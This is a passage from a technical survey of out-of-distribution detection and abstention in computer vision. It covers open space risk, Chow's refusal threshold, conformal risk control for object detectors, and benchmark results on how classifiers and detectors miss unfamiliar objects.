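The limit on sharp changes matters for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones, a case that Fang and colleagues left open. If the density of unfamiliar inputs is zero at a familiar example and cannot rise quickly, few unfamiliar inputs can lie nearby. Convexity guarantees that everything between two familiar examples is also familiar, but this can tell us little about the remaining familiar inputs. If nearly all of them lie on the edge of a disc, the area spanned by any finite number of examples still leaves out nearly all of that edge.

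*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) questions how useful non-uniform learnability guarantees are in general, because the number of examples needed depends on a best hypothesis that nobody knows yet. The objection is weaker for the algorithm that relies on a gap. Developers still can't know in advance how much data they will need, but the algorithm's error on unfamiliar inputs is zero from the start, so they can test it on fresh familiar examples and stop collecting data when it accepts enough of them.

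The negative theorems rule out an algorithm that works across a whole family of problems, but a particular detector may still separate people from llamas very well. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. This is hard to check because a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs depends on both, and the training set in these theorems contains only familiar ones. Some methods do train on a sample of unfamiliar inputs, but the sample may not resemble the ones that turn up later. Experiments are needed to find out whether the scores of real classifiers separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

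### Open space risk

Open-set recognition deals with the same difficulty by penalising a classifier for claiming too much territory. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from the known training examples open space. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier recognises $x$ as a known class and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk is the share of the recognised region that lies in open space $O$:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{B} f(x)\,dx}$$

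Here $B$ is a large ball that contains the training examples and the open space around them. Training minimises a weighted sum of the open space risk and the error on the training data.

Let $B$ be a disc of radius 100, let photographs of people fill a disc of radius 10 inside it, and count everything outside the smaller disc as open space. A straight boundary through the centre of $B$, with all the photographs on one side, accepts half of $B$. Open space makes up 98% of that half, so the open space risk is 98%. The risk falls to 31% for a circle of radius 12 around the photographs, and to zero for a circle of radius 10.

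Open space risk measures volume, so it does not depend on where unfamiliar objects fall. If some llamas have features that fall among those of the people, the circle of radius 10 accepts them even though its open space risk is zero. It also rejects a person whose posture puts them just outside the training examples. Choosing the radius therefore requires an assumption about unfamiliar objects, much like choosing $\tau$.

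### Trading answers for errors

An input can be perfectly familiar and still too ambiguous to classify. For such inputs, Chow's rule sets the threshold on the highest class probability $p_{\max}$ at $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the cost of a refusal relative to a wrong answer. For any threshold $t$, the answer rate $A$, the error rate among the answers $e$ and the expected cost per input $C$ are

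$$A(t) = P(p_{\max} \ge t), \qquad e(t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,1 - p_{\max} \mid p_{\max} \ge t\,], \qquad C(t) = A(t)\,e(t) + \lambda\,(1 - A(t))$$

Suppose that after an earthquake the software sorts 1,000 photographs of houses into damaged and undamaged. It gives the more likely label a probability of 0.98 for 500 photographs, 0.95 for 200, 0.80 for 150, 0.70 for 100 and 0.60 for 50. If these probabilities are right, the expected numbers of errors in the five groups are 10, 10, 30, 30 and 20. Each refusal counts as 0.1 of an error.

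| Refuse below | Answer rate | Expected errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 100 |
| 0.65 | 95% | 80 | 8.4% | 85 |
| 0.75 | 85% | 50 | 5.9% | 65 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 20 | 2.9% | 50 |
| 0.97 | 50% | 10 | 2.0% | 60 |

The total penalty is lowest at a threshold of 0.90, which is $1-\lambda$. Refusing a photograph from the 0.80 group avoids 0.2 expected errors and adds a penalty of 0.1. Refusing one from the 0.95 group adds the same penalty but avoids only 0.05 expected errors. The general relation between errors and refusals that Chow derived in 1970 follows the same logic. Answers to inputs at the threshold $t$ are wrong with probability $1-t$, so each extra refusal there removes $1-t$ expected errors. If the probabilities are correct, a developer could therefore calculate the error rate from the refusals alone, without labels.

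When the probabilities are incorrect, refusing more often can raise the error rate among the answers. Suppose 100 of the houses in the 0.98 group have a collapsed ground floor under an unbroken roof, and the software calls all of them undamaged. At a threshold of 0.90, the error rate is 16.9% instead of 2.9%. Raising the threshold to 0.97 increases it to 21.6%, because the software then refuses 200 houses that it would mostly get right and still answers on the collapsed ones.

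For an object detector, the comparable decision is whether to report a candidate box. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose a rule based on the number $m$ of false alarms that a user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability $p$ of being a real object, keeping it costs $1-p$ expected false alarms and dropping it costs $mp$, so the detector should keep the box when

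$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+m}$$

A user who would accept nine false alarms per avoided miss keeps every box that has at least a 10% probability of being correct. But when Taylor and colleagues tested a widely used detector, 11–18% of the labelled objects had no matching box at any threshold, so accepting more false alarms could not recover them.

### A limit on missed objects

Conformal risk control, the method of *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), does not need correct probabilities. It can set a detector's threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays below a chosen limit $b$. The developer runs the detector on $n$ labelled calibration images that played no part in its training. For image $i$, the loss $L_i(t)$ is the share of labelled objects without a matching box that scores at least $t$. The method then chooses the highest threshold for which

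$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + 1\right) \le b$$

With 99 calibration photographs and a limit of 10%, the losses may total at most 9. If they total 15.2 at a threshold of 0.5, 11.0 at 0.4, 8.7 at 0.3 and 6.1 at 0.2, the developer picks 0.3 from these four.

The added 1 is the loss if the detector misses everything in the next image. If the developer could choose the threshold from the true losses of all 100 images, including the new one, and the images were exchangeable, each image would have the same expected loss of at most $b$. The developer can't see the new image's loss, so they assume the worst. This can only lower the threshold, and a lower threshold never misses more objects, so the limit still holds. The added 1 also means that small calibration sets can't support strict limits. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 calibration images, even if the detector misses nothing in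 them.

The argument fails for losses that can get worse as the setting becomes more cautious, such as the error rate among the answers on the earthquake photographs. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to such losses and applies them to image classifiers that may abstain. An older fix, described in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), replaces each loss with the largest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. This keeps the guarantee but makes the system more cautious than necessary.

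A limit on the loss controls only the errors that the loss counts. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) first set a threshold on the number of boxes, then enlarge the boxes and add possible class labels until these also meet their limits. Both losses they describe for the first step compare the number of boxes with the number of objects and ignore position. If a yard holds four people and the detector draws four boxes around the washing, the loss is zero. The error appears only in the next step, when the boxes have to grow very large to contain the people. Taylor and colleagues reran the method on standard test photographs with a 2% limit on the first step. The loss was 2.0%, with an average of 11.5 boxes per image.

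Taylor and colleagues' loss requires a box that overlaps the object enough and belongs to the right group of classes. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls misses for a single alarm per image, which avoids matching boxes to objects but doesn't limit how many separate fires the detector misses.

### An average over scenes

The guarantee applies to an average over all possible calibration sets and new images. Suppose 80% of the photographs show yards in daylight, where the detector misses 2% of the people, and 20% show yards at dusk, where it misses 42%. The average is 10%, so a 10% limit holds despite the high miss rate at dusk. Andéol and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions.

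Taylor and colleagues measured this effect in an unreviewed preprint. They set a limit of 20% on missed objects and chose a single threshold for road photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. In fog the detector missed 25.1% of the objects, and its miss rate exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data. A separate threshold for each kind of weather reduced the miss rate to about 19% in all four, but the detector then raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

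At night, a threshold set on clear-day data missed 28–36% of the objects. Separate night thresholds restored the 20% limit, but with many more false alarms, 43 to 117 per image. Separate thresholds also require the software to identify the conditions it is in, and the camera-only weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not reliably detect fog.

A 10% limit on misses is an average, so it doesn't give the probability of detecting a particular person at dusk. Even if that probability were known, using Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that someone is there after a non-detection would still require a prior.

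### Objects that nobody labelled

An object without a label adds nothing to the loss. If annotators could see and label only a share $v$ of the people in every scene, and the detector never finds the rest, a limit of $b$ on labelled objects allows a true miss rate of

$$1 - v(1-b)$$

In the district where half the people are under roofs, $v$ is 0.5, and a system that meets a 10% limit can still miss 55% of the people. More calibration photographs with the same kind of labels would not change this figure.

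Annotators can also disagree about objects that are visible. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, applied the method to a detector of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one of four radiologists marked as nodules of 3 mm or more, all four agreed on only 928. With a 10% limit on missed nodules per scan, the detector averaged 2.25 false alarms per scan when lesions counted as nodules only if at least three radiologists had marked them, and 118 when one radiologist's mark was enough.

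The method met its target on average under both definitions, finding about 91% of the nodules. The guarantee was equally valid for both, but a radiologist would have little use for a list of more than a hundred false alarms. The guarantee also doesn't establish which definition is right. If the single radiologist was correct about some of those lesions, a detector calibrated on the stricter definition could miss them while staying within its limit.

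### Calibration data from somewhere else

Exchangeability fails when conditions change after calibration, and also when an opponent chooses the inputs. Methods for shifted data replace exchangeability with other assumptions. According to Taylor and colleagues, the limit holds under an arbitrary shift only if a penalty is added to it. The penalty depends on the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. If the penalty is 0.3, a limit of 10% becomes 40%. If every calibration photograph shows bare roofs in July and every new one shows snow, the sources have no picture in common. The distance is then 1, its maximum, and the limit provides no information.

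One extension gives less weight to calibration images that seem unlike the new ones. Taylor and colleagues note that the penalty in its bound is unknown in practice, so users must choose the weights by judgement. Another approach reweights the calibration images by the ratio of how common each kind of image is now to how common it was before. This requires a good estimate of that ratio and assumes that images that look the same are still equally likely to contain the same objects. Calibrating by group, such as fog or night, avoids both requirements but needs a correct group label for each image and exchangeability within the group.

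An OOD detector could be used to withdraw the guarantee whenever new images look unfamiliar, which would probably catch the snow. But the guarantee covers images together with the objects in them, and the objects can change while the images look the same. If tarpaulins covered woodpiles in the calibration photographs but shelter people after an earthquake, the new photographs may look just like the old ones. In that case, the detector would have no basis for flagging them, and the share of people missed would rise.

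## Experiments on image classifiers

The impossibility theorems do not determine how well a particular score works on a particular collection of photographs. To measure this, researchers train a classifier on some classes, show it new images from those classes and from others, and check whether images from the training classes score higher. Most of these experiments use ImageNet, whose main version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, or CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain thumbnail-sized images in 10 and 100 classes.

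### How the scores work

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used as their baseline. It depends only on the gaps between logits. A photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 and another with logits of 1, −2 and −3 both get 0.94, although every logit in the second is three points lower. The energy score keeps that difference:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

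When the constant $T$ (the "temperature") is 1, the first photograph has an energy of −4.07 and the second −1.07. Higher energy indicates a less familiar image.

Mahalanobis distance uses the features $h$ instead of the logits. The developer computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training set, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the features normally vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of normal variation:

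$$M(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another, unrelated to it, 0.5. An image two units from the class average along the first feature scores 1, which is unremarkable. An image the same distance away along the second scores 16.

OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult published in 2016, adds an "unknown" class to a finished classifier. For each known class, the developer records how far the logits of training images lie from the class's average logits, and fits a statistical distribution to the largest of these distances. For a new image, the distribution gives a weight $w_k$ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the image lies further out than nearly all the training images. OpenMax moves that share of the logit to the unknown class and then applies softmax as usual:

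$$\hat z_k = (1-w_k)\,z_k, \qquad \hat z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_k w_k z_k$$

If the logits are 4, 1 and 0 and only the top class has a weight, of 0.9, its logit falls to 0.4 and the 3.6 removed becomes the logit for "unknown". The unknown class then gets 88% of the probability.

Outlier exposure changes the training itself. The developer collects sample outliers and trains the network to divide its confidence equally among the $K$ known classes whenever it sees one:

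$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss for the correct label $y$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. An outlier with logits of 4, 1 and 0 adds 2.40 to the second term before weighting. If the three classes had equal probabilities, it would add 1.10, the minimum.

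*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares many scores that need no retraining. The table gives the AUROC of four of them, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets. Park and colleagues took these figures from an earlier benchmark.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
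| Maximum softmax | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.802 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.879 | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.667 |
| OpenMax | 0.890 | 0.785 | 0.862 | 0.835 |

An AUROC of 0.84 means that about one pair in six is ranked in the wrong order. Progress since 2016 has been modest. Park and colleagues propose a method that measures how sharply the energy curves as the features change. Its best variant averages 0.879 over the four columns, against 0.844 for maximum softmax.

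### What confidence and distance measure

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not close the gap, because these scores do not measure whether an image comes from a different source. A confidence score measures how clearly one known label beats the others, and a feature distance measures how unusual the features are. Both often correlate with a change of source, which is why the scores do better than guessing, so the experiments look for cases where the correlation fails.

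In the simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of new images from those classes correctly. They then showed it dogs, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In the network's feature space, dogs lay almost exactly where cats did. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, and its training doesn't reward it for learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks, so its confidence didn't reveal that the dogs were unfamiliar either.

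Networks trained on all of ImageNet have learned far more features, so Li and colleagues tested how well those features could separate familiar from unfamiliar images at best. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that receives the features of both kinds of image along with labels saying which are which, information that no working detector has. The oracle still could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside the usual 1,000. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as the minimum for any method that uses the same features, although a more flexible oracle might do somewhat better, since a linear classifier only approximates the best possible one.

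Working detectors fell well short of the oracle, and much of the shortfall came from irrelevant features. Mahalanobis distance weights each feature by how much it varies among familiar images, but that variation doesn't show which features would reveal a llama. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to pick out the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that help detect one kind of unfamiliar image can hurt detection of another. With one network, keeping the 32 main directions of variation in ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD combined improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of texture close-ups and wildlife photographs. Developers therefore can't tell which features to keep unless they know what kinds of unfamiliar images the system will encounter.

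Confidence scores can also be misleadingly low on familiar images. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, which splits the softmax probability among three correct labels. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs of this kind with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The networks made the opposite error on pictures of striped textures, giving them about the same confidence as familiar images. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, maximum softmax had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning it misclassified about two thirds of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

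### Larger networks, ensembles and sample outliers

Performance improves slowly as networks get larger and their training data more varied. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested was trained on images from across the internet, and its oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best practical score remained well below the oracle at every size. Adding a confidence score to a feature distance helped some networks on textures but gave no consistent gain on the other two datasets.

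An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. If one network assigns two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another assigns them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, the same as if both networks had given 0.5 and 0.5. Comparing the individual outputs separates ambiguity in the image from disagreement between the networks, and many researchers treat disagreement as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it vanishes as familiar examples accumulate and the plausible models converge, even though unfamiliar images still exist.

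They tested this by estimating the range of plausible settings for the last layer of one network, and detection did get worse as the training set grew. They did not train ensembles of whole networks. They also assume that enough familiar data determines a network's behaviour on every image, but large networks trained separately may still give different outputs for images far from any training example.

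Training on sample outliers has a different drawback. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, and it became better at detecting most kinds of new class, though not handwritten digits. It also became more than 10% less accurate on altered images of the classes it was trained on, such as blurred or noisy ones. Outlier training may therefore make it harder for a system to recognise the man under the foil blanket as a person, which would be more useful than only flagging him as strange.

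An alternative is to add an extra class for everything else and train the network to assign outliers to it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "everything else". The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

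Generative models don't use labels. They learn the probability density $p(x)$ of the familiar images, and an image with low density counts as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density model ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so −2 and +2 get the same score, although unfamiliar inputs are almost never negative. Its AUROC is 0.855. A model that wrongly centres the familiar data far to the left ranks larger values as less familiar and reaches 0.921, the best possible AUROC in this example.

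The best ranking depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})/p(x)$, but a model of the familiar data estimates only the denominator. A diffusion model (the type behind many image generators) trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting unfamiliar wildlife images but failed badly on textures, because it could reconstruct them accurately without having trained on them. Li and colleagues therefore call for methods that directly estimate how likely an input is to come from a different source. Such methods require some assumption about the other sources, as the learning theorems also imply.

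### Where the scores do well

A score that measures something other than an image's origin can still be useful if it correlates with origin in a given setting. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested this on a practical task, sorting 15,675 photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy". The unfamiliar images were cars, textures and flowers. For the methods that need outliers, Shah used 1,600 photographs from a separate collection of unusual ImageNet-style images. The table gives the AUROC for each unfamiliar set and the accuracy on leaves, averaged over the five classes.

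| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy on leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 93.4% |
| Energy, without retraining | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 93.4% |
| A separate yes/no output per class | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 93.6% |
| Energy, retrained with outliers | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 92.3% |
| Extra class for outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 94.4% |

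Maximum softmax did worse than guessing on cars and flowers, and switching to energy on the same network changed almost nothing. Retraining the network to give leaves low energy and outliers high energy cut the FPR95 on flowers to 21%, from 100% with maximum softmax, and barely lowered accuracy on leaves.

Sample outliers generalised much better here than in the experiment with keyboards and porcupines. One likely reason is that apple leaves are a very narrow category, so nearly any varied set of outliers can teach the network what a leaf is not. The test was also easier because none of the three unfamiliar sets contained an apple leaf with a disease missing from the training set, which would be like showing dogs to a network trained on cats. All the leaves also came from one collection, so a network could do well partly by recognising that collection's style of photography, which would help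 less in another orchard.

Shah also found that the original network's features contained information that was missing from its output. The distance from a flower's features to those of the five nearest training leaves gave an AUROC of 0.81. Shah reports two different figures for maximum softmax on flowers, 0.415 and 0.58, both far below 0.81.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores for detecting unfamiliar images, using networks trained in several ways, and found that no score was always best. On convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbouring patches, energy and similar scores did best when the unfamiliar images were close to the familiar ones, and scores based on the geometry of the features came to match them as the images became more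 different. On vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, scores that measure how badly a simplified model reconstructs the features were more often among the best.

These patterns varied with the shape of the feature space, such as how tightly each class clusters around its average. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a program to turn eight measurements of that shape into a shortlist of promising scores, without using any unfamiliar images from the network being measured. They judged each shortlist by the gap between its best member and the best of all 22 scores. The shortlists cut this gap by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score.

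That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. A shortlist held about eight scores, and the user would still have to pick the right one without unfamiliar images to test them on. Random shortlists of the same size cut the shortfall by about 30% to 61%. The method also worked well only between two related convolutional designs. It did about as well as a random shortlist for 47 ImageNet networks and for vision transformers.

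### Errors in the benchmarks

All these results depend on the images labeled unfamiliar being unfamiliar to the network. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned office documents in which a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, which is worse than chance. In about two thirds of the pairs, it ranked a memo, which was labeled unfamiliar, as more familiar than a document labeled familiar. The detector's ranking was correct and the memos were mislabeled, because the network had trained on memos and the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector also included memos.

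Balachandran removed the memos, retrained the network and repeated the test. The AUROC for the same class rose to 0.911. The error had produced a recognisable pattern, in which a linear classifier trained with the correct labels separated the memos perfectly while every detector without labels did badly. Balachandran turned this pattern into a check and tried it on constructed cases, where it found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It also flagged one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, but that pair was hard and not a leak. The error is therefore easy to make when building a new test by relabelling a known class, but the usual practice of taking unfamiliar images from another dataset seems to avoid it.

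The error does not explain Li and colleagues' results on dogs either, since their network had never trained on dogs. Balachandran found a similar gap after correcting the error. In 19 clean settings, which included text and documents as well as images, a classifier with labels reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without labels mostly scored lower. For classes close to the familiar ones, the gap was usually between 0.02 and 0.10. In the hardest case it was 0.29.

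Other errors affect results less obviously. Balachandran recounts that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that more than half the images in some widely used "unfamiliar" test sets showed objects from familiar ImageNet classes. A detector that accepts such an image as familiar is correct but is marked wrong. Large networks can also score higher than they should. Some of the best networks in a comparison by Li and colleagues had already trained on the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs, and their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped although their ordinary accuracy barely changed. As training sets grow to cover much of the internet, it becomes harder to find test images that a network has certainly never seen.

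### Predicting accuracy without labels

A developer who can't tell whether a classifier is right about each image might instead estimate its accuracy on a new batch as a whole. One method, average thresholded confidence, starts from labelled validation images. If the classifier gets 90% of them right, the developer sets a confidence threshold that 90% of them exceed. If 72% of the images in a new, unlabelled batch exceed that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 72%. Another method estimates accuracy from how often several classifiers agree on the batch.

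Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, 27 of them image datasets. For each dataset they compared the predicted order of the models with their true order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, and $n$ is the number of models. $\rho$ is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If a method swaps the best two of three models, $\rho$ is 0.5.

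Many methods did well on synthetic corruption, where researchers add blur, noise or artificial fog to existing test images. Nine of the ten had a correlation above 0.7 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but none did on wildlife photographs from camera traps in new places. On chest X-rays of women who were ill, a group on which the models did especially badly, the average correlation was −0.25, so the predicted order tended to be backwards. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes such failures. For example, a model may learn that blond hair goes with women and then confidently label a blond man as not blond. The method uses that high confidence as a sign of high accuracy.

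The results don't divide cleanly between synthetic and natural changes. Nine methods scored above 0.7 on photographs of known objects against new backgrounds, but only two did on a corrupted version of a smaller ImageNet. On satellite images from later years and other regions, one method, average thresholded confidence, scored 0.96, while another scored −0.31. Some method might therefore work for a classifier trained on July images and used on January snow, but the developer would need labelled winter images to find out which.

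A high correlation shows that a method can pick the better of two models for a new dataset, but not that its accuracy estimates are close to the true values. A method could rank all the models correctly and still overestimate every accuracy by 20 points. Even an accurate estimate for the whole batch would not identify the images that the classifier gets wrong.

### One score for a whole image

The experiments in this section give each image one score and compare it with one fact about the image. This suits photographs with one main subject, but an aerial photograph of a yard can contain a dozen objects, most of them familiar. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that their results may not apply to object detection.

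One reason is that ResNet networks, which appear in many of these experiments, average features across the whole photograph, typically over a grid of 7 by 7 cells. If an unfamiliar object changes the features of only one cell, the average moves by 1/49 of what it would if the object filled the picture, and the object's contribution to the squared Mahalanobis distance shrinks by a factor of about 2,400. Real cells also respond to their surroundings, so the loss is usually less extreme, but the woman at dusk, with her four grey pixels, would still hardly change the score.

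An AUROC can't capture such a miss, because it treats each image as a single case. If the classifier labels the photograph "garden" and the score marks it as familiar, the test counts both as correct, even though neither reveals the man under the foil blanket. A high score is not much more informative, because it applies to the whole photograph and doesn't show where the unfamiliar object is or how many there are. An operator who checks the yard and finds a llama therefore has no reason to keep looking for the man.

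## Experiments on object detectors

An object detector gives each object its own box and scores, so in principle it can report the llama and the man under the foil blanket separately, provided it draws a box around each.

### Where a detector loses an object

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) studied two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN (2015) and RetinaNet (2017), and traced each missed object to the step where it was lost. Both detectors turn an image into features and propose boxes that might contain an object. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN starts from a dense grid of boxes and keeps the 1,000 that look most like objects of any kind. RetinaNet has no such filter and passes on all 163,206 of its boxes.

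One part of the network then adjusts the edges of each box, while another scores the box for every known class and for background. The confidence threshold, which Miller and colleagues set at 0.3, removes low-scoring boxes. If several remaining boxes of the same class overlap heavily, the detector keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes the others as duplicates.

To match an object, a box had to have an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the object's true box. This value is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of the same size that are offset by a third of their width have a value of 0.5, because they share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds.

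The detector can miss the woman at any of these steps. The table gives each step's share of the misses on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes.

| Step | How the detector loses the woman | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | No proposed box fits her well enough | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Adjustment | A box fits her until the network moves its edges | 2.5% | 0.1% |
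| Classification | Every box that fits her scores too low for any known class, so she becomes background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Classification | A box that fits her gets a different class, such as "dog" | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Removal of duplicates | A loose box around her and the shed scores higher, so the detector deletes the box that fits | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the 36,335 objects, and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. Misses here include objects that got a box with the wrong class or a badly placed box. All the objects belonged to classes the detectors had trained on, yet the most common failure by far was classifying a well-placed box around an object as background.

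A lower threshold can recover some of those objects, but not one for which the detector produced no box. This may partly explain why some objects in Taylor and colleagues' tests had no match at any threshold.

The cause of a miss is hard to guess from a detector's output. About 40% of the misses on COCO looked like position errors, because there was a badly fitting box nearby. But the box adjustment step caused at most 2.5% of misses. In most of the apparent position errors, a better box had existed, but the classifier had scored it too low.

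The causes of misses on standard photographs also do not carry over to other settings. Miller and colleagues tested the detectors on images from robots that searched tunnels for survivors, backpacks and other objects in a competition. The detectors, retrained for this task, missed about 17% of the objects and classified 83% to 95% of those as background. When a person turned books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot, the detectors missed 38% to 49% of them, mostly by confusing one class with another.

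The exact shares are specific to this generation of detectors. Some newer designs, such as DETR and its successors, have no grid of boxes and no separate step for deleting duplicates, so they can't miss an object in quite the same ways. They still have to select which candidate boxes to report.

### How training turns objects into background

During training, the software compares each candidate box with the labels people drew on the photograph. If a box fits a labelled object, its correct answer is that object's class; otherwise, it is "background". *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) explains that this procedure assumes the labels are exhaustive and treats every unlabelled region as a negative example.

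Suppose a training photograph contains a llama, but the only labelled classes are person, car and dog. If the network gives the llama's box a background probability of 0.3, the usual training loss is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11. Training therefore pushes the network to classify llamas as background, and it does the same for a person whom the labellers overlooked.

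Background examples also far outnumber examples of objects. A COCO test photograph contains about seven labelled objects on average, whereas RetinaNet considers more than 160,000 boxes in an image of ordinary size. Developers have ways to compensate for this imbalance, but Miller and colleagues think it still causes misses.

Training has not directly suppressed an object that never appeared in the training photographs, labelled or not. But the network still has to classify it, and background already includes everything from trees to frisbees. If the object doesn't resemble any known class, background is usually the best available label.

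An OOD score comes too late to correct this, because it needs a box that has already passed the confidence threshold. The share of unknown objects that the system marks as unknown is therefore a product:

$$\text{unknown recall} = P(\text{box}) \times P(\text{marked unknown} \mid \text{box})$$

A better OOD score can only help a detector identify more of the unknown objects it has already boxed. If the detector draws boxes around 5% of the unknown objects, unknown recall cannot exceed 5%, even with a perfect OOD score.

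### Unknown objects in FindMeIfYouCan

Until recently, the standard benchmark for OOD detection in object detectors measured only how well a score separated familiar boxes from unfamiliar ones, using AUROC and FPR95. Researchers trained a detector on either Pascal VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, or BDD100k, which consists of driving scenes. They then ran it on ordinary test photographs, where every box counted as familiar, and on photographs that were supposed to contain none of its known classes, where every box counted as unfamiliar.

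The benchmark didn't check what was inside a box. Montoya and colleagues show a photograph of camels in which the detector missed the camels and reported a car that wasn't there. If the OOD score flags the false car, the benchmark counts a success. The benchmark also left out photographs in which the detector found no boxes. With a standard Faster R-CNN, these made up 59% of one test set and 27% to 45% of the other three.

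Some of the photographs also contained unlabelled objects from known classes. Montoya and colleagues found people, or parts of people, in 106 of them and dining tables in 142. The original labellers had often marked the forks and plates but not the table. A detector that correctly reported one of these tables would have been penalised.

Their replacement, *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), contains 7,767 hand-checked photographs and uses labels on the unknown objects to count how many of them a detector finds. The near set contains objects that resemble a class in Pascal VOC, such as zebras, which resemble horses, and foxes, which resemble dogs. The far set contains objects that don't closely resemble any of those classes. Detectors trained on driving scenes are also tested on a farther set. A separate measure of image similarity also placed this set farthest from the training data.

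Montoya and colleagues tested four detectors with about a dozen out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. On average, the systems correctly marked about 14% of the unknown objects in the near set. In the farther set, the share fell to about 3% for scores that use the detector's output, with or without its features, and to about 9% for scores that use only features or earlier layers of the network.

The table shows where the loss occurs for one detector, Faster R-CNN with the energy score, on the unknown objects in the COCO photographs. The last row is 100% minus the other two.

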